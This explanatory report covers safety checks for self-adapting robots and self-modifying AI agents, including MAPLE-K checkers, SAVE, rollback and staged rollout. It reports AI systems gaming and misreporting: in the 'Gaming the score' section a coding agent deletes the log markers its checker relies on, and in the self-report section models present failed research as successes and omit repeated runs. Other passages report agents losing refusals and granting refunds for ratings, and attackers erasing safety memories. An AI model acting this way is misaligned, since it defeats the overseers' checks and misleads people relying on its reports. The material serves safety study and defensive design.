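The simulation omits hazards that the robot has never observed. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Making 20 trips without meeting a forklift would be weak evidence of safety, because if forklifts appeared independently on 14% of trips, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trips without a forklift, and they must include the hours when forklifts are at work.

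### Randomised parameters and sets of models

Engineers can make a policy less dependent on one simulation by varying the simulation during training, a method called *domain randomisation*. In the warehouse, they could draw a new friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.6 for each practice run. The policy would then have to work on floors with any friction in that range, including the real one.

Randomising over a wide range of friction makes the new controller too cautious, just as assuming the lowest friction did for the fallback controller. At 2 m/s, a controller that can't sense the floor's grip would have to start braking 2.04 m from an obstacle. If measurements show that friction lies between 0.15 and 0.25, the engineers can randomise over that range instead and reduce the distance to 1.36 m. They have to repeat the measurements from time to time because, as the survey *Reinforcement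 Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes, a real system drifts while its simulator stays the same.

Recent results are consistent with a benefit from randomisation but don't isolate its effect. DREAM varies the positions of objects, and Agentic RSR also varies the camera's position and how accurately the robot carries out its actions. Neither system is reported to vary friction. Eight of the ten solutions that succeeded in Agentic RSR's simulations also worked on the real robot, but Li and colleagues report no comparison without randomisation.

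Another approach is to train an ensemble of simulators and penalise a policy when it enters situations where their predictions differ. Singh tried this with five models that shared most of their layers. Of two policies trained on the original recording, one stood still and the other fell in every trial. In a simulator trained on far more data, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated run after a single step.

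A stricter method, called *safe policy improvement*, keeps every model that is consistent with the data. It accepts a new policy π′ in place of the old policy π only if

V_M(π′) ≥ V_M(π) for every model M in the set,

where V_M is the expected reward in that model. The warehouse robot's set would include both the level floor and the sloping one. A controller that brakes 0.34 m from a pallet does well on the first but crashes on the way back on the second, so the method would reject it until the robot had also measured a stop in the other direction. Delgrange notes that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments, and that newer work with neural networks still lacks practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

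*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes improving the simulator with two competing algorithms. One searches for the policy whose real and simulated rewards differ most, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that difference. This focuses the corrections on errors that training would exploit. But a robot on a new site has little data about how an untried policy would really perform, and testing the policy there carries the risk that the simulation was supposed to avoid.

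If forklifts are absent from the data and from every model, none of these methods will add them to the simulated shortcut. Engineers can add them by hand after asking the warehouse staff or checking traffic records. Otherwise, Delgrange suggests having the verifier mark the route as uncertified. The robot can then keep to the main corridor.

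## Software agents that rewrite their own tools, code and weights

The warehouse robot can change only what its engineers made adjustable, such as its friction value or turning controller. A software agent built on a language model can change much more of itself, because most of it is text and code, which a language model can write. Suppose the warehouse also uses such an agent to assign deliveries to the robots and plan their routes. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the model's actions and returns the results.

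Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts that an agent can change:

- The *weights* are the model's parameters. The agent changes them by training the model further, often on examples the model has generated, and saves the new values.
- The *memory* is text stored outside the model. After a delivery, the agent might save the note "the aisle past the loading dock saves two minutes". When a similar task comes up, the surrounding program finds the note and adds it to the model's input.
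- The *tools* are programs the model can call. If the agent writes a program that calculates routes, it can save the program and use it again.
- The *workflow* is the code that determines the order of the steps, for instance whether the agent makes one plan or makes three and picks the best.

If θ stands for all four parts, τ for the record of a task and r for the feedback on it, each update has the form

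θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where f is the update procedure. Staff can read a new note or program before they accept it. New weights are millions or billions of numbers, which they can assess only by testing the model.

### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). The model writes a *self-edit*, which consists of training examples for itself and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL allows only data and settings for a fixed training procedure.

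In the main experiment, SEAL had to absorb facts from short passages of text. For each passage, it went through these steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains on the passage and the statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write lists like the one that produced the most accurate copy.

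Steps 2 and 3 test whether a self-edit teaches the facts, and step 4 trains the model to write better self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues ran the procedure twice, each time with 50 passages and five lists per passage, so they trained 500 copies in total. At 30 to 45 seconds per copy, training them one at a time would take four to six hours. The table shows the percentage of questions about new passages that a model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly.

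| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and statements from the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and statements from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better statements added 7.3 percentage points with one passage at a time but only 2.8 with 200 passages together, where most of the gain came from having any statements at all.

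A second experiment used visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. In each self-edit, the model chose how to vary the example puzzles and how to train on them. After the model had practised writing self-edits, 72.5% of them led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. This result comes from only eight test puzzles, with five self-edits each. Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them when people chose the settings.

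With SEAL, the model's accuracy on earlier passages also fell gradually as it learned new ones. Every training passage came with questions and correct answers, but a deployed agent reads documents without them, so it can't tell whether a particular self-edit helped. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but a model that misread a passage might put the same mistake into both the statements it trains on and the test.

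### An agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and overwrite files. The language model's weights never change, so all improvement comes from changes to the surrounding code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The system archives every copy that still works, even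 one that scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included a tool that replaces part of a file instead of the whole file, and a workflow that makes several attempts and picks the best. Keeping weaker agents also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse.

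Many of the improvements carried over to a newer language model, with which the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. They transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

Choosing the best of many agents probably inflated some of the scores, as it does when engineers choose among many policies in a simulator. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it.

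### Gaming the score

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a test run without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed.

The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. To measure the fault, a separate checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers from the logging code despite instructions not to change them. The fault was still there, but the checker could no longer detect it.

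The comments in the edited code describe the change as a switch to a "structured format", so the code alone isn't enough to tell whether the model was trying to evade the check. The selection process would favour this agent either way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

A score can also be wrong without any gaming. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading code, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded. Grading them closed the gap. A system that keeps or favours agents by score could neglect a good modification for the same reason,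 with no error message.

### What newer systems change

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its own rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can also modify the procedure by which it makes modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a task.

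In July 2026 the startup Weco presented AIDE², in which one agent rewrote another's code for eight days without supervision. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news site, the system found seven successive improvements, which also helped on new tasks. Hidden tests reduced cheating but did not end it. Huxiu's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) adds that some apparent speed-ups were false, and that hidden tests work better against cheating than instructions in the prompt.

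It is less clear whether these agents also get better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume they do, because editing an agent is a programming task. Their system outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the edits, which gives this assumption some support. The first of the two overviews found no evidence that the improved agent in AIDE² was better at producing the next improvement.

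Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edits its own weights directly. Its score on a set of unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The same overview cites an analysis in which checking the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement.

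### Loss of refusals during ordinary use

All these systems select changes for performance, so a change can make an agent less safe without lowering its score. Shao and colleagues tested for this in each of the four parts. To test memory, they had an agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save its strategies. To test workflow, they used an optimiser to rearrange another agent's steps to improve its programming. They then asked both agents to write harmful code.

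| Change and outcome | Before | After | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B and the workflow agent used Qwen2.5-72B. The agents changed during harmless work, and harmful requests were used only to measure the damage. The new workflow also looked harmless, since it only made three attempts and combined them. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and a working attack program is more detailed than a refusal or a mock-up. The memory agent was reminded to treat memories as reference material, and the workflow agent was reminded to consider safety when combining answers, but neither reminder restored the original behaviour.

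Updating a model's weights by training it on self-generated tasks had a similar effect. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measured refusals in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models under two self-training methods. The refusal rate fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% in 500 steps, and most of the drop occurred in the first 200. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training afterwards, but its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

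Memory can damage an agent's behavior more abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. In related tests, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models histories they had written. The models acted against the interests of users or the company in 72% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. A reminder reduced the rate to 51%. Because the histories were constructed, these percentages don't indicate how often real use would produce such memories.

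Agents can introduce weaknesses into their tools during ordinary work, although exploiting them might take a hostile file. In one test, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it in a riskier one, such as unpacking an archive that might contain file names designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe. A separate test hid malicious code in popular software projects. The best model refused only 7% of these projects, or 69% when the prompt told it to assess their safety first.

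*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect of memory with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The share of harmful tasks they then carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2 to 14 percentage points. In the household, the share rose from 21% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 30% to 39% for Claude.

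A control experiment ruled out longer input as the main cause. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks without memories, 51% with them, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the content of the memories, which mostly show how to complete a task and rarely show when to decline one. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

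Attackers can exploit the same mechanism. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they can add near-copies of a safety-related memory until the agent merges or deletes the original. Attackers can also poison training data.

Automated training can also improve safety if developers measure it. Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods to correct faults such as deception in other models, rather than in themselves. The best method still made a model safer in a separate behavioural audit, which is better evidence than a score the agents had worked to raise.

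### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent that changes itself can also report on how well the change worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI that tested how far such reports can be trusted. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

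GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement, but both models presented their work as a success. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score, and their transcripts show that they had noticed this problem. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both reports also barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on, and described mechanisms that had little effect.

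Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a result, just as selection does. If an agent tested a change to the braking code that had no effect ten times on the old warehouse floor and reported only the shortest stop, the reported distance would average about 0.26 m instead of 0.34 m because stops ordinarily vary. Every number in the report could be correct, but a reader would need the other nine distances to see that nothing had improved.

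Owen and Bye studied two models on one task and say it is unclear whether the models were cheating or confused. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a broader assessment, which found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. Self-changing agents add another difficulty because the same model may make the change, choose the tests and interpret the results, so one misunderstanding can affect all three.

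### From software agents to robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot or a vehicle. The closest was by Zhao and colleagues, who had a language model choose actions in a simulated household, such as opening or placing an object. Their result is relevant to machines that plan with a language model and remember past tasks. For example, the warehouse's routing agent might retrieve its note about the aisle past the loading dock while people are working there. The percentages above do not apply to the robot's braking controller, which receives no requests that it could refuse.

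Improving code by trial and error also suits software agents better than robots. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Programming tasks come with tests, and a failed attempt on an isolated computer harms nobody. A robot can safely try new code only in a simulation, and the selection process may favor code that succeeds only because the simulation is inaccurate.

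A convenient score for a robot may also omit the most serious failures. Suppose the warehouse scores new braking programs by deliveries per hour. A program that brakes later will score higher. If it causes a collision once in 10,000 deliveries, there is a 98% chance that a test of 200 deliveries will include no collisions.

Something similar to the deleted markers could plausibly happen in the warehouse. An agent that can edit the robot's logging code could get a perfect braking score if it stopped recording long slides. The monitor that detected the slippery floor uses the same log, so it would also stop working. The engineers can prevent this by recording the slides on a separate device that the agent can't modify.

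## Checking a proposed change before it is installed

The basic MAPE-K loop applies whatever its planning step produces, even a friction value from a faulty sensor. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, adds two checks before the robot carries out the plan. The first is a new step in the loop called *Legitimate*, which is the L in the project's name for its loop, MAPLE-K. The second is a separate program called the trustworthiness checker.

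*Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, by Larsen, Ali and colleagues, describes a project to let a robot update its own software when its surroundings change in a way its designers did not foresee, while staying at least as safe as before. Engineers normally respond to such changes by developing a new version of the software and certifying it again, which is expensive.

### What the Legitimate step does

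The Legitimate step takes a plan, such as "install this turning controller, which assumes a friction coefficient of 0.2", and checks whether the robot would still meet its requirements under the plan's stated assumptions, allowing for uncertainty. The requirements cover performance as well as safety, because otherwise a robot could meet them by never moving and delivering nothing.

The Legitimate step can use three kinds of test. The first is a virtual experiment in a digital twin, where the warehouse robot could make thousands of simulated turns at different speeds and with different loads. The second is model checking, which covers every behaviour that a simplified mathematical model allows, whereas a simulation covers only the cases somebody chose to run. The third is an experiment on the real robot, and the step defines this experiment at least partly by itself. If the plan fails, the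 loop can look for another, and if none passes, people can update the adaptation software by hand.

Larsen and colleagues describe four industrial uses. In one, a robot that dismantles old laptops finds a screw it can't remove, plans a change to its tool or the force it applies, and tests the plan in simulation before carrying it out. In another, robots share a production line with people. When someone moves unexpectedly, the system plans new robot motions and simulates them under worst-case conditions before using them.

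A third use concerns *Gunnerus*, a Norwegian research ship that its owners lengthened by 5 metres in 2018. An accurate model of the original ship's motion exists, but there are few data on how the longer ship moves. The project plans to combine the old model with a neural network trained on those data. When the combined model's predictions become poor, the loop records new data, looks for the main cause of the error and updates the model. The Legitimate step then tests whether the updated model predicts better. If it doesn't, the loop goes back to planning.

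### Why a second checker guards the robot

To learn how the longer ship responds to its controls, the loop may need the ship to sail a zig-zag course, which is dangerous near rocks or other vessels. The loop requests this course while it is still collecting the data it will use to plan an update, so a check that examined only finished updates would not cover the request.

The loop therefore has to send its requests to the robot through the trustworthiness checker, at least when the requests are meant to reduce the loop's own uncertainty. The checker tests a few basic rules and would allow the zig-zag only if the ship had enough clear water around it.

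Larsen and colleagues keep a second check for plans that have passed the Legitimate step, because that step may have relied on wrong assumptions. For example, it might approve a manoeuvre because the water was clear, and a fishing boat might then sail into the area. The checker also needs evidence that the Legitimate step checked the plan. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the checker could request a verification certificate or use its record of earlier exchanges between the loop and the robot.

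The two checks also work at different speeds. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) notes that conventional MAPE-K loops are unsuitable for controllers that act 20 to 50 times a second. The Legitimate step can run simulations for minutes if the robot is in a safe slow mode. A checker between the loop and the robot's controls may have only a fraction of a second, which is a good reason to limit it to simple rules.

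The checker is already available as software. According to robosapiensIO's *Trustworthiness Checker*, a tutorial for the project's platform, it is a separate program that reads a specification and checks whether streams of messages from the robot satisfy it. For the warehouse robot, the streams could be its speed, its distance from the nearest obstacle and the friction value μ, and the specification could require the distance to the obstacle to exceed the robot's stopping distance.

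*Methods to produce MAPE-K trustworthiness checkers ensuring safe self-adaptation (Fraunhofer lead)*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the project's more ambitious plan, in which a tool generates checkers from a formal specification and proves them correct. The project plans to integrate these checkers in 2026, its third year. According to robosapiensIO's feature list, developers have integrated a first version and tried it on the TurtleBot 4, a small robot for teaching and research, and on its simulator. The list includes trials of several other parts of the platform on the ship, but none of the checker.

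### What the evaluations have tested

The project's published evaluations mostly concern the steps around the Legitimate step, and the work on whole robots has been done in simulators. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin trained to forecast a robot's next movements and raise an alarm when the forecast looks abnormal. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 for a simulated ferry and 0.96 for a simulated office robot. For the office robot, the twin classed every forecast as confident, which Isaku and colleagues regard as possible overconfidence. Approving new controllers would be harder for a twin, because it would have to predict movements the robot has never made.

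Two other groups looked for situations the loop should handle. Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, searched for small changes to a planned route that make a vessel wander off course. A vessel that adapts properly should detect such a route and respond. They ran the search on a simulated tanker and two simulated underwater vessels, and its effectiveness varied by vessel. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a vision-language model to generate people's movements in a simulated building, aiming to make a robot break a rule such as keeping its distance. These scenes produced more varied robot behaviour than a baseline method did.

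Neither group tested a working Legitimate step, because the vessels and the robot did not yet have one. The scenes could later become test cases for that step.

Engineers can also verify the loop's own design. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers a robot that unscrews laptop screens and uses a variant of the MAPE-K loop. One requirement is that the software can reach its planning step. Proving this rules out a design in which the robot can never plan, but does not show whether a given plan is safe. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda by Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, including several members of the project, still lists assurance after an adaptation among the open problems.

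### Testing the tests

A new component may pass every test because it is good or because the tests are weak. *Mutation analysis* helps to distinguish the two. Engineers damage copies of the component, called mutants, and count how many fail the tests.

In the warehouse, testers could deliberately alter the new braking controller so that it never allows more than 0.5 m for stopping. Tests at the slow-mode speed of 1.15 metres per second would not detect this fault, because the robot needs only 0.34 m to stop at that speed. A single test at 2 metres per second would detect it, because the robot then needs 1.02 m.

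*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight neural networks that detect objects for three robots. It made the mutants by switching off randomly chosen parts of a network while the network was running, with 54 combinations of settings. The tests detected a mutant if, on at least one image, it missed objects that the original network found, or reported extra ones, more often than chance would explain. The table gives results for a network that finds laptop screws and one that finds faces.

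| Test images | Mutants detected | Objects the mutants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Screws, normal lighting (25 images) | 11 of 54 | 0.0% |
| Screws, varied exposure (125 images) | 54 of 54 | 0.6% |
| Faces, 1 to 3 per image | 54 of 54 | 49.9% |
| Faces, 4 to 9 per image | 54 of 54 | 32.0% |
| Faces, 10 or more per image | 54 of 54 | 19.2% |

A company that tested its screw detector only in normal lighting would have missed most of the damage. Part of the difference may come from the number of images, since a set five times as large is more likely to include one that exposes a mutant.

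For the face detector, all three test sets detected every mutant, so the usual count did not help in choosing between them. Lu and colleagues therefore propose finer measures, such as the share of objects missed, and treat a higher share as a sign of a better test set. That interpretation is debatable, because a high share may only mean that the network is fragile on those images. Engineers would still want to test it on crowded scenes if the robot will work in them.

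The mutants were also all made by randomly damaging a perception network. Such damage does not resemble a wrong friction value, so a test set that catches these mutants could still pass a controller that brakes too late.

### SAVE: situations as states

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that checks a system's behaviour during use and changes the controller if the check fails. The paper's example is an autonomous ship among other vessels.

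SAVE starts from the operational design domain. Vázquez and colleagues illustrate this with three attributes: the density of type A vessels and the density of type B vessels (each none, low or high), and the time to a possible collision (short or long). Each combination of values is a *situation*, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. Tests before deployment show how often each situation leads to each of the others or to a failure. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

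During a voyage, SAVE repeats the following steps:

1. It records the current situation and any failure, and updates the transition probabilities.
2. A model checker, PRISM, calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.
3. SAVE subtracts the permitted limit from that chance to get the *criticality score*. If the score for the current situation is zero or less, the ship carries on.
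4. Otherwise, SAVE calculates a score for every possible starting situation and finds the worst. It deletes all the transitions out of that situation, so that the model stays there for ever once it arrives.
5. It recalculates the scores and removes further situations until the model meets the requirements or the number removed reaches a limit.

The new controller is the old one with a list of situations to avoid. If engineers have prepared several controllers, SAVE chooses one that violates no requirement and is least likely to take the ship outside its design domain.

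An invented model with two situations, open water and busy water, shows how the steps work. A ship in open water enters busy water with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is. From busy water, it either returns to open water or has a near-collision, which counts as a failure. In tests, 2 of 100 visits to busy water ended in a near-collision. After a fast ferry service opens, 5 of the next 10 visits end in one. The permitted limit is 0.95.

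| Data used | Near-collisions per visit | Chance of one within 50 situations | Criticality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 2% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Tests and new visits together | 6.4% | 0.41 | 0 |
| New visits only | 50% | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The ship's response depends on how quickly SAVE discounts old data. If it simply adds the new visits to the record, it makes no change, even though half of them ended in a near-collision. If it uses only the new visits, it removes busy water from the model, and the calculated chance of a near-collision falls to zero.

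### The 14 successes and what they assumed

Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants of a simplified ship model, which they made by randomly changing the model's transition probabilities. With a fixed controller, every variant violated at least one requirement. SAVE found a controller that met the requirements for 14 of the 20, removing at most four situations each time. The researchers call these results preliminary.

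The requirements were very weak: over the next 50 situations, one allowed up to a 99% chance of having too little time to react, and the other allowed up to a 95% chance of a near-catastrophic collision. If the chance were the same in every situation, a ship could have a 5.8% risk of a near-catastrophic collision each time and still meet the second limit, since 1 − 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.95. In the invented model, a ship with a near-collision on one in five visits to busy water would also pass, since its overall chance would be 82%. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure could bring a model under a given limit, and the 14 successful controllers were not safe by any ordinary standard.

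The second weakness is that the removal step, in deleting the transitions out of busy water, also deletes the transition to a near-collision. In the model, a ship that has entered busy water is therefore permanently safe. Vázquez and colleagues interpret this as a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. But a real ship needs time and distance to stop, and the other vessels keep moving. The calculation is valid only if the ship can stay out of busy water or stop safely in it, and the model checker doesn't test either condition. The researchers intend to add crash stops and a fuller simulation in later work.

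A machine can avoid some situations but not others. The warehouse robot could avoid an aisle where forklifts cross by taking another route, but it can't avoid a slippery floor that covers the whole building. Removing "slippery floor" from its model would therefore have the same effect as switching the robot off.

### One estimate behind several checks

Suppose the robot estimates from test stops that the new coating's friction coefficient is between 0.15 and 0.25, with a best estimate of 0.2. The planning step proposes a braking controller that allows 1.1 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the coefficient is 0.2, the robot needs 1.02 m, so the controller passes with 8 cm to spare. If it is 0.15, the robot needs 1.36 m and would still be moving at about 0.87 m/s when it reached the pallet.

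The robot can check this controller in three ways and get the same wrong answer each time, because all three checks depend on the same estimate of the floor's friction coefficient, μ = 0.2. The digital twin simulates a floor with this value, the model checker analyses a model that uses it, and the trustworthiness checker reads it from the shared knowledge store to evaluate its rule. The checks can therefore repeat the same error even if the three programs share no code.

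If three checks rely on a shared estimate that can make them fail together, passing all three would be much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If each check missed 10% of unsafe changes, only one unsafe change in a thousand would pass three independent checks, but one in ten would pass three checks that always failed together.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem. They put "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor information leads to wrong perception, which their design can't solve. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) states more generally that a proof about a model applies to the real system only while the system and its surroundings behave as the model assumes.

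The simplest improvement is to check the controller with the least favourable value consistent with the data. A checker that used 0.15 would reject the 1.1 m allowance.

However, the range of 0.15 to 0.25 came from the same stops as the best estimate. If the robot made them all in a clean aisle, the friction in a dusty aisle could be outside that range. Engineers therefore need a second source of data for at least one check, such as a friction measurement by the staff.

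The robot can also keep testing the assumption after the change. If the friction coefficient is at least 0.15, the robot should need no more than 0.34 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it needs more and the distance measurement is sound, the check used a wrong value, and the robot should return to its slow mode without waiting for a collision.

### Installing the change in stages

Some mistakes will pass every check, so engineers usually limit how much harm a new component can do at first.

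Engineers can begin by running the new controller alongside the old one, often called *shadow mode*. Both controllers receive the same sensor readings, but only the old one drives the robot, and a log records what the new one would have done. This reveals crashes, calculations that take too long and absurd commands without letting the new controller put anyone at risk.

Shadow mode can't show what would happen if the new controller's commands were carried out. If the new turning controller would have entered a corner faster, the log contains that command but not the slide that might have followed. Once the two controllers' commands differ, the new one also receives readings from a path it would not have taken.

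The next stage is to test the new controller where a mistake would do little damage. The robot could brake in front of a foam block in an empty aisle, starting at 1.15 m/s. The proposed controller allows about 0.36 m to stop from that speed. If the friction coefficient is really 0.15, the robot needs 0.45 m and hits the foam at about 0.5 m/s. The engineers would then learn that the friction estimate was wrong without damaging anything. They should repeat the trial in several aisles, because a single aisle could be as misleading as the original stops were.

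If the slow trials succeed, the engineers can raise the speed in steps, since the energy in a collision grows with the square of the speed. They can then allow ordinary deliveries at night, when few people are about, and finally normal work. In a fleet, one robot can go through all these stages before the others receive the change. Engineers need statistics to decide how many successful trips justify each step, and a few dozen trips provide little evidence about rare accidents.

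Each stage needs a stopping rule written in advance. Otherwise, engineers may explain away the first bad result because they have already put much work into the change.

### Going back to an earlier version

*Rollback* means replacing a new component with an earlier version that the engineers have kept. The most recent earlier version may not be safe. The warehouse robot's original controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, so going back to it would bring back the collisions. The robot should instead return to the slow mode, which engineers have tested for the new floor. They need to choose the rollback version before installing the new component and check that it still suits the current conditions.

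A rollback must also restore everything that changed with the update. If the robot restores its slow-mode controller but keeps a friction value that the faulty update wrote, the old code may run with the wrong number. The same applies to alarm thresholds, maps and, for a software agent, saved memories. Engineers can avoid this by storing and restoring each version as a complete set. They should also mark the data that the faulty version collected, so that the robot doesn't learn from it later.

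Changing controllers during a turn could cause a slide, so the robot should normally stop first. If it is already in danger, it needs a fallback controller that can act at once, and it can roll back afterward. Rollback can't undo a collision, so it can't replace the checks before installation.

### What the system must not be able to edit

All these protections fail if the system can change them, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers its checker looked for. A robot could do this without anything resembling intent. If its adaptation process selects versions that cause few alarms, it may keep one that happens to switch off the monitor.

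Self-adaptive systems already keep the adaptation manager separate from the programs it manages, as in the Rainbow framework, an early platform for MAPE-K. This protects the manager from faults in those programs, but offers no protection from the manager's own faults. MAPLE-K adds that protection with a trustworthiness checker between the manager and the robot.

*Rule based dynamic safety monitoring for mobile robots* proposes a similar barrier inside the robot's software. Engineers write the safety rules separately from the main program, describing behaviour that can be observed from outside and the corrective action for each violation. Because the rules don't depend on how the main program works, a rule such as "Stop if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" can stay the same when a new neural network replaces the old controller.

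For the warehouse robot, three things should be out of the adaptation software's reach:

- The monitor, like its log, should be on a separate device, with its own access to the speed and distance sensors.
- The checker should run on hardware that the adaptation software can't write to, and should be the only route by which a change can reach the controller.
- The program that performs a rollback, and the stored version it restores, should be read-only for the robot. Otherwise a faulty update could overwrite the copy that would replace it.

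People will still have to change the protections from time to time. A new controller that brakes more gently will produce longer stops, and a monitor set for the old controller will raise an alarm at every one. *DynSRV* (Kristensen, Wright and colleagues) presents a language for monitors that lets their rules change during operation without losing the monitor's record of past events. This is convenient when a robot's requirements change, but it also gives a faulty or hostile program a way to weaken the rules. The adaptation software may propose a new rule, but a person should decide whether to install it.

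## Which evidence of safety survives an update

After an update passes its checks, engineers still have to decide how much of their earlier evidence applies to the changed system. They usually organise that evidence in a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. Engineers derive each component's requirements from those of the whole system, and must maintain the safety case for as long as the system operates.

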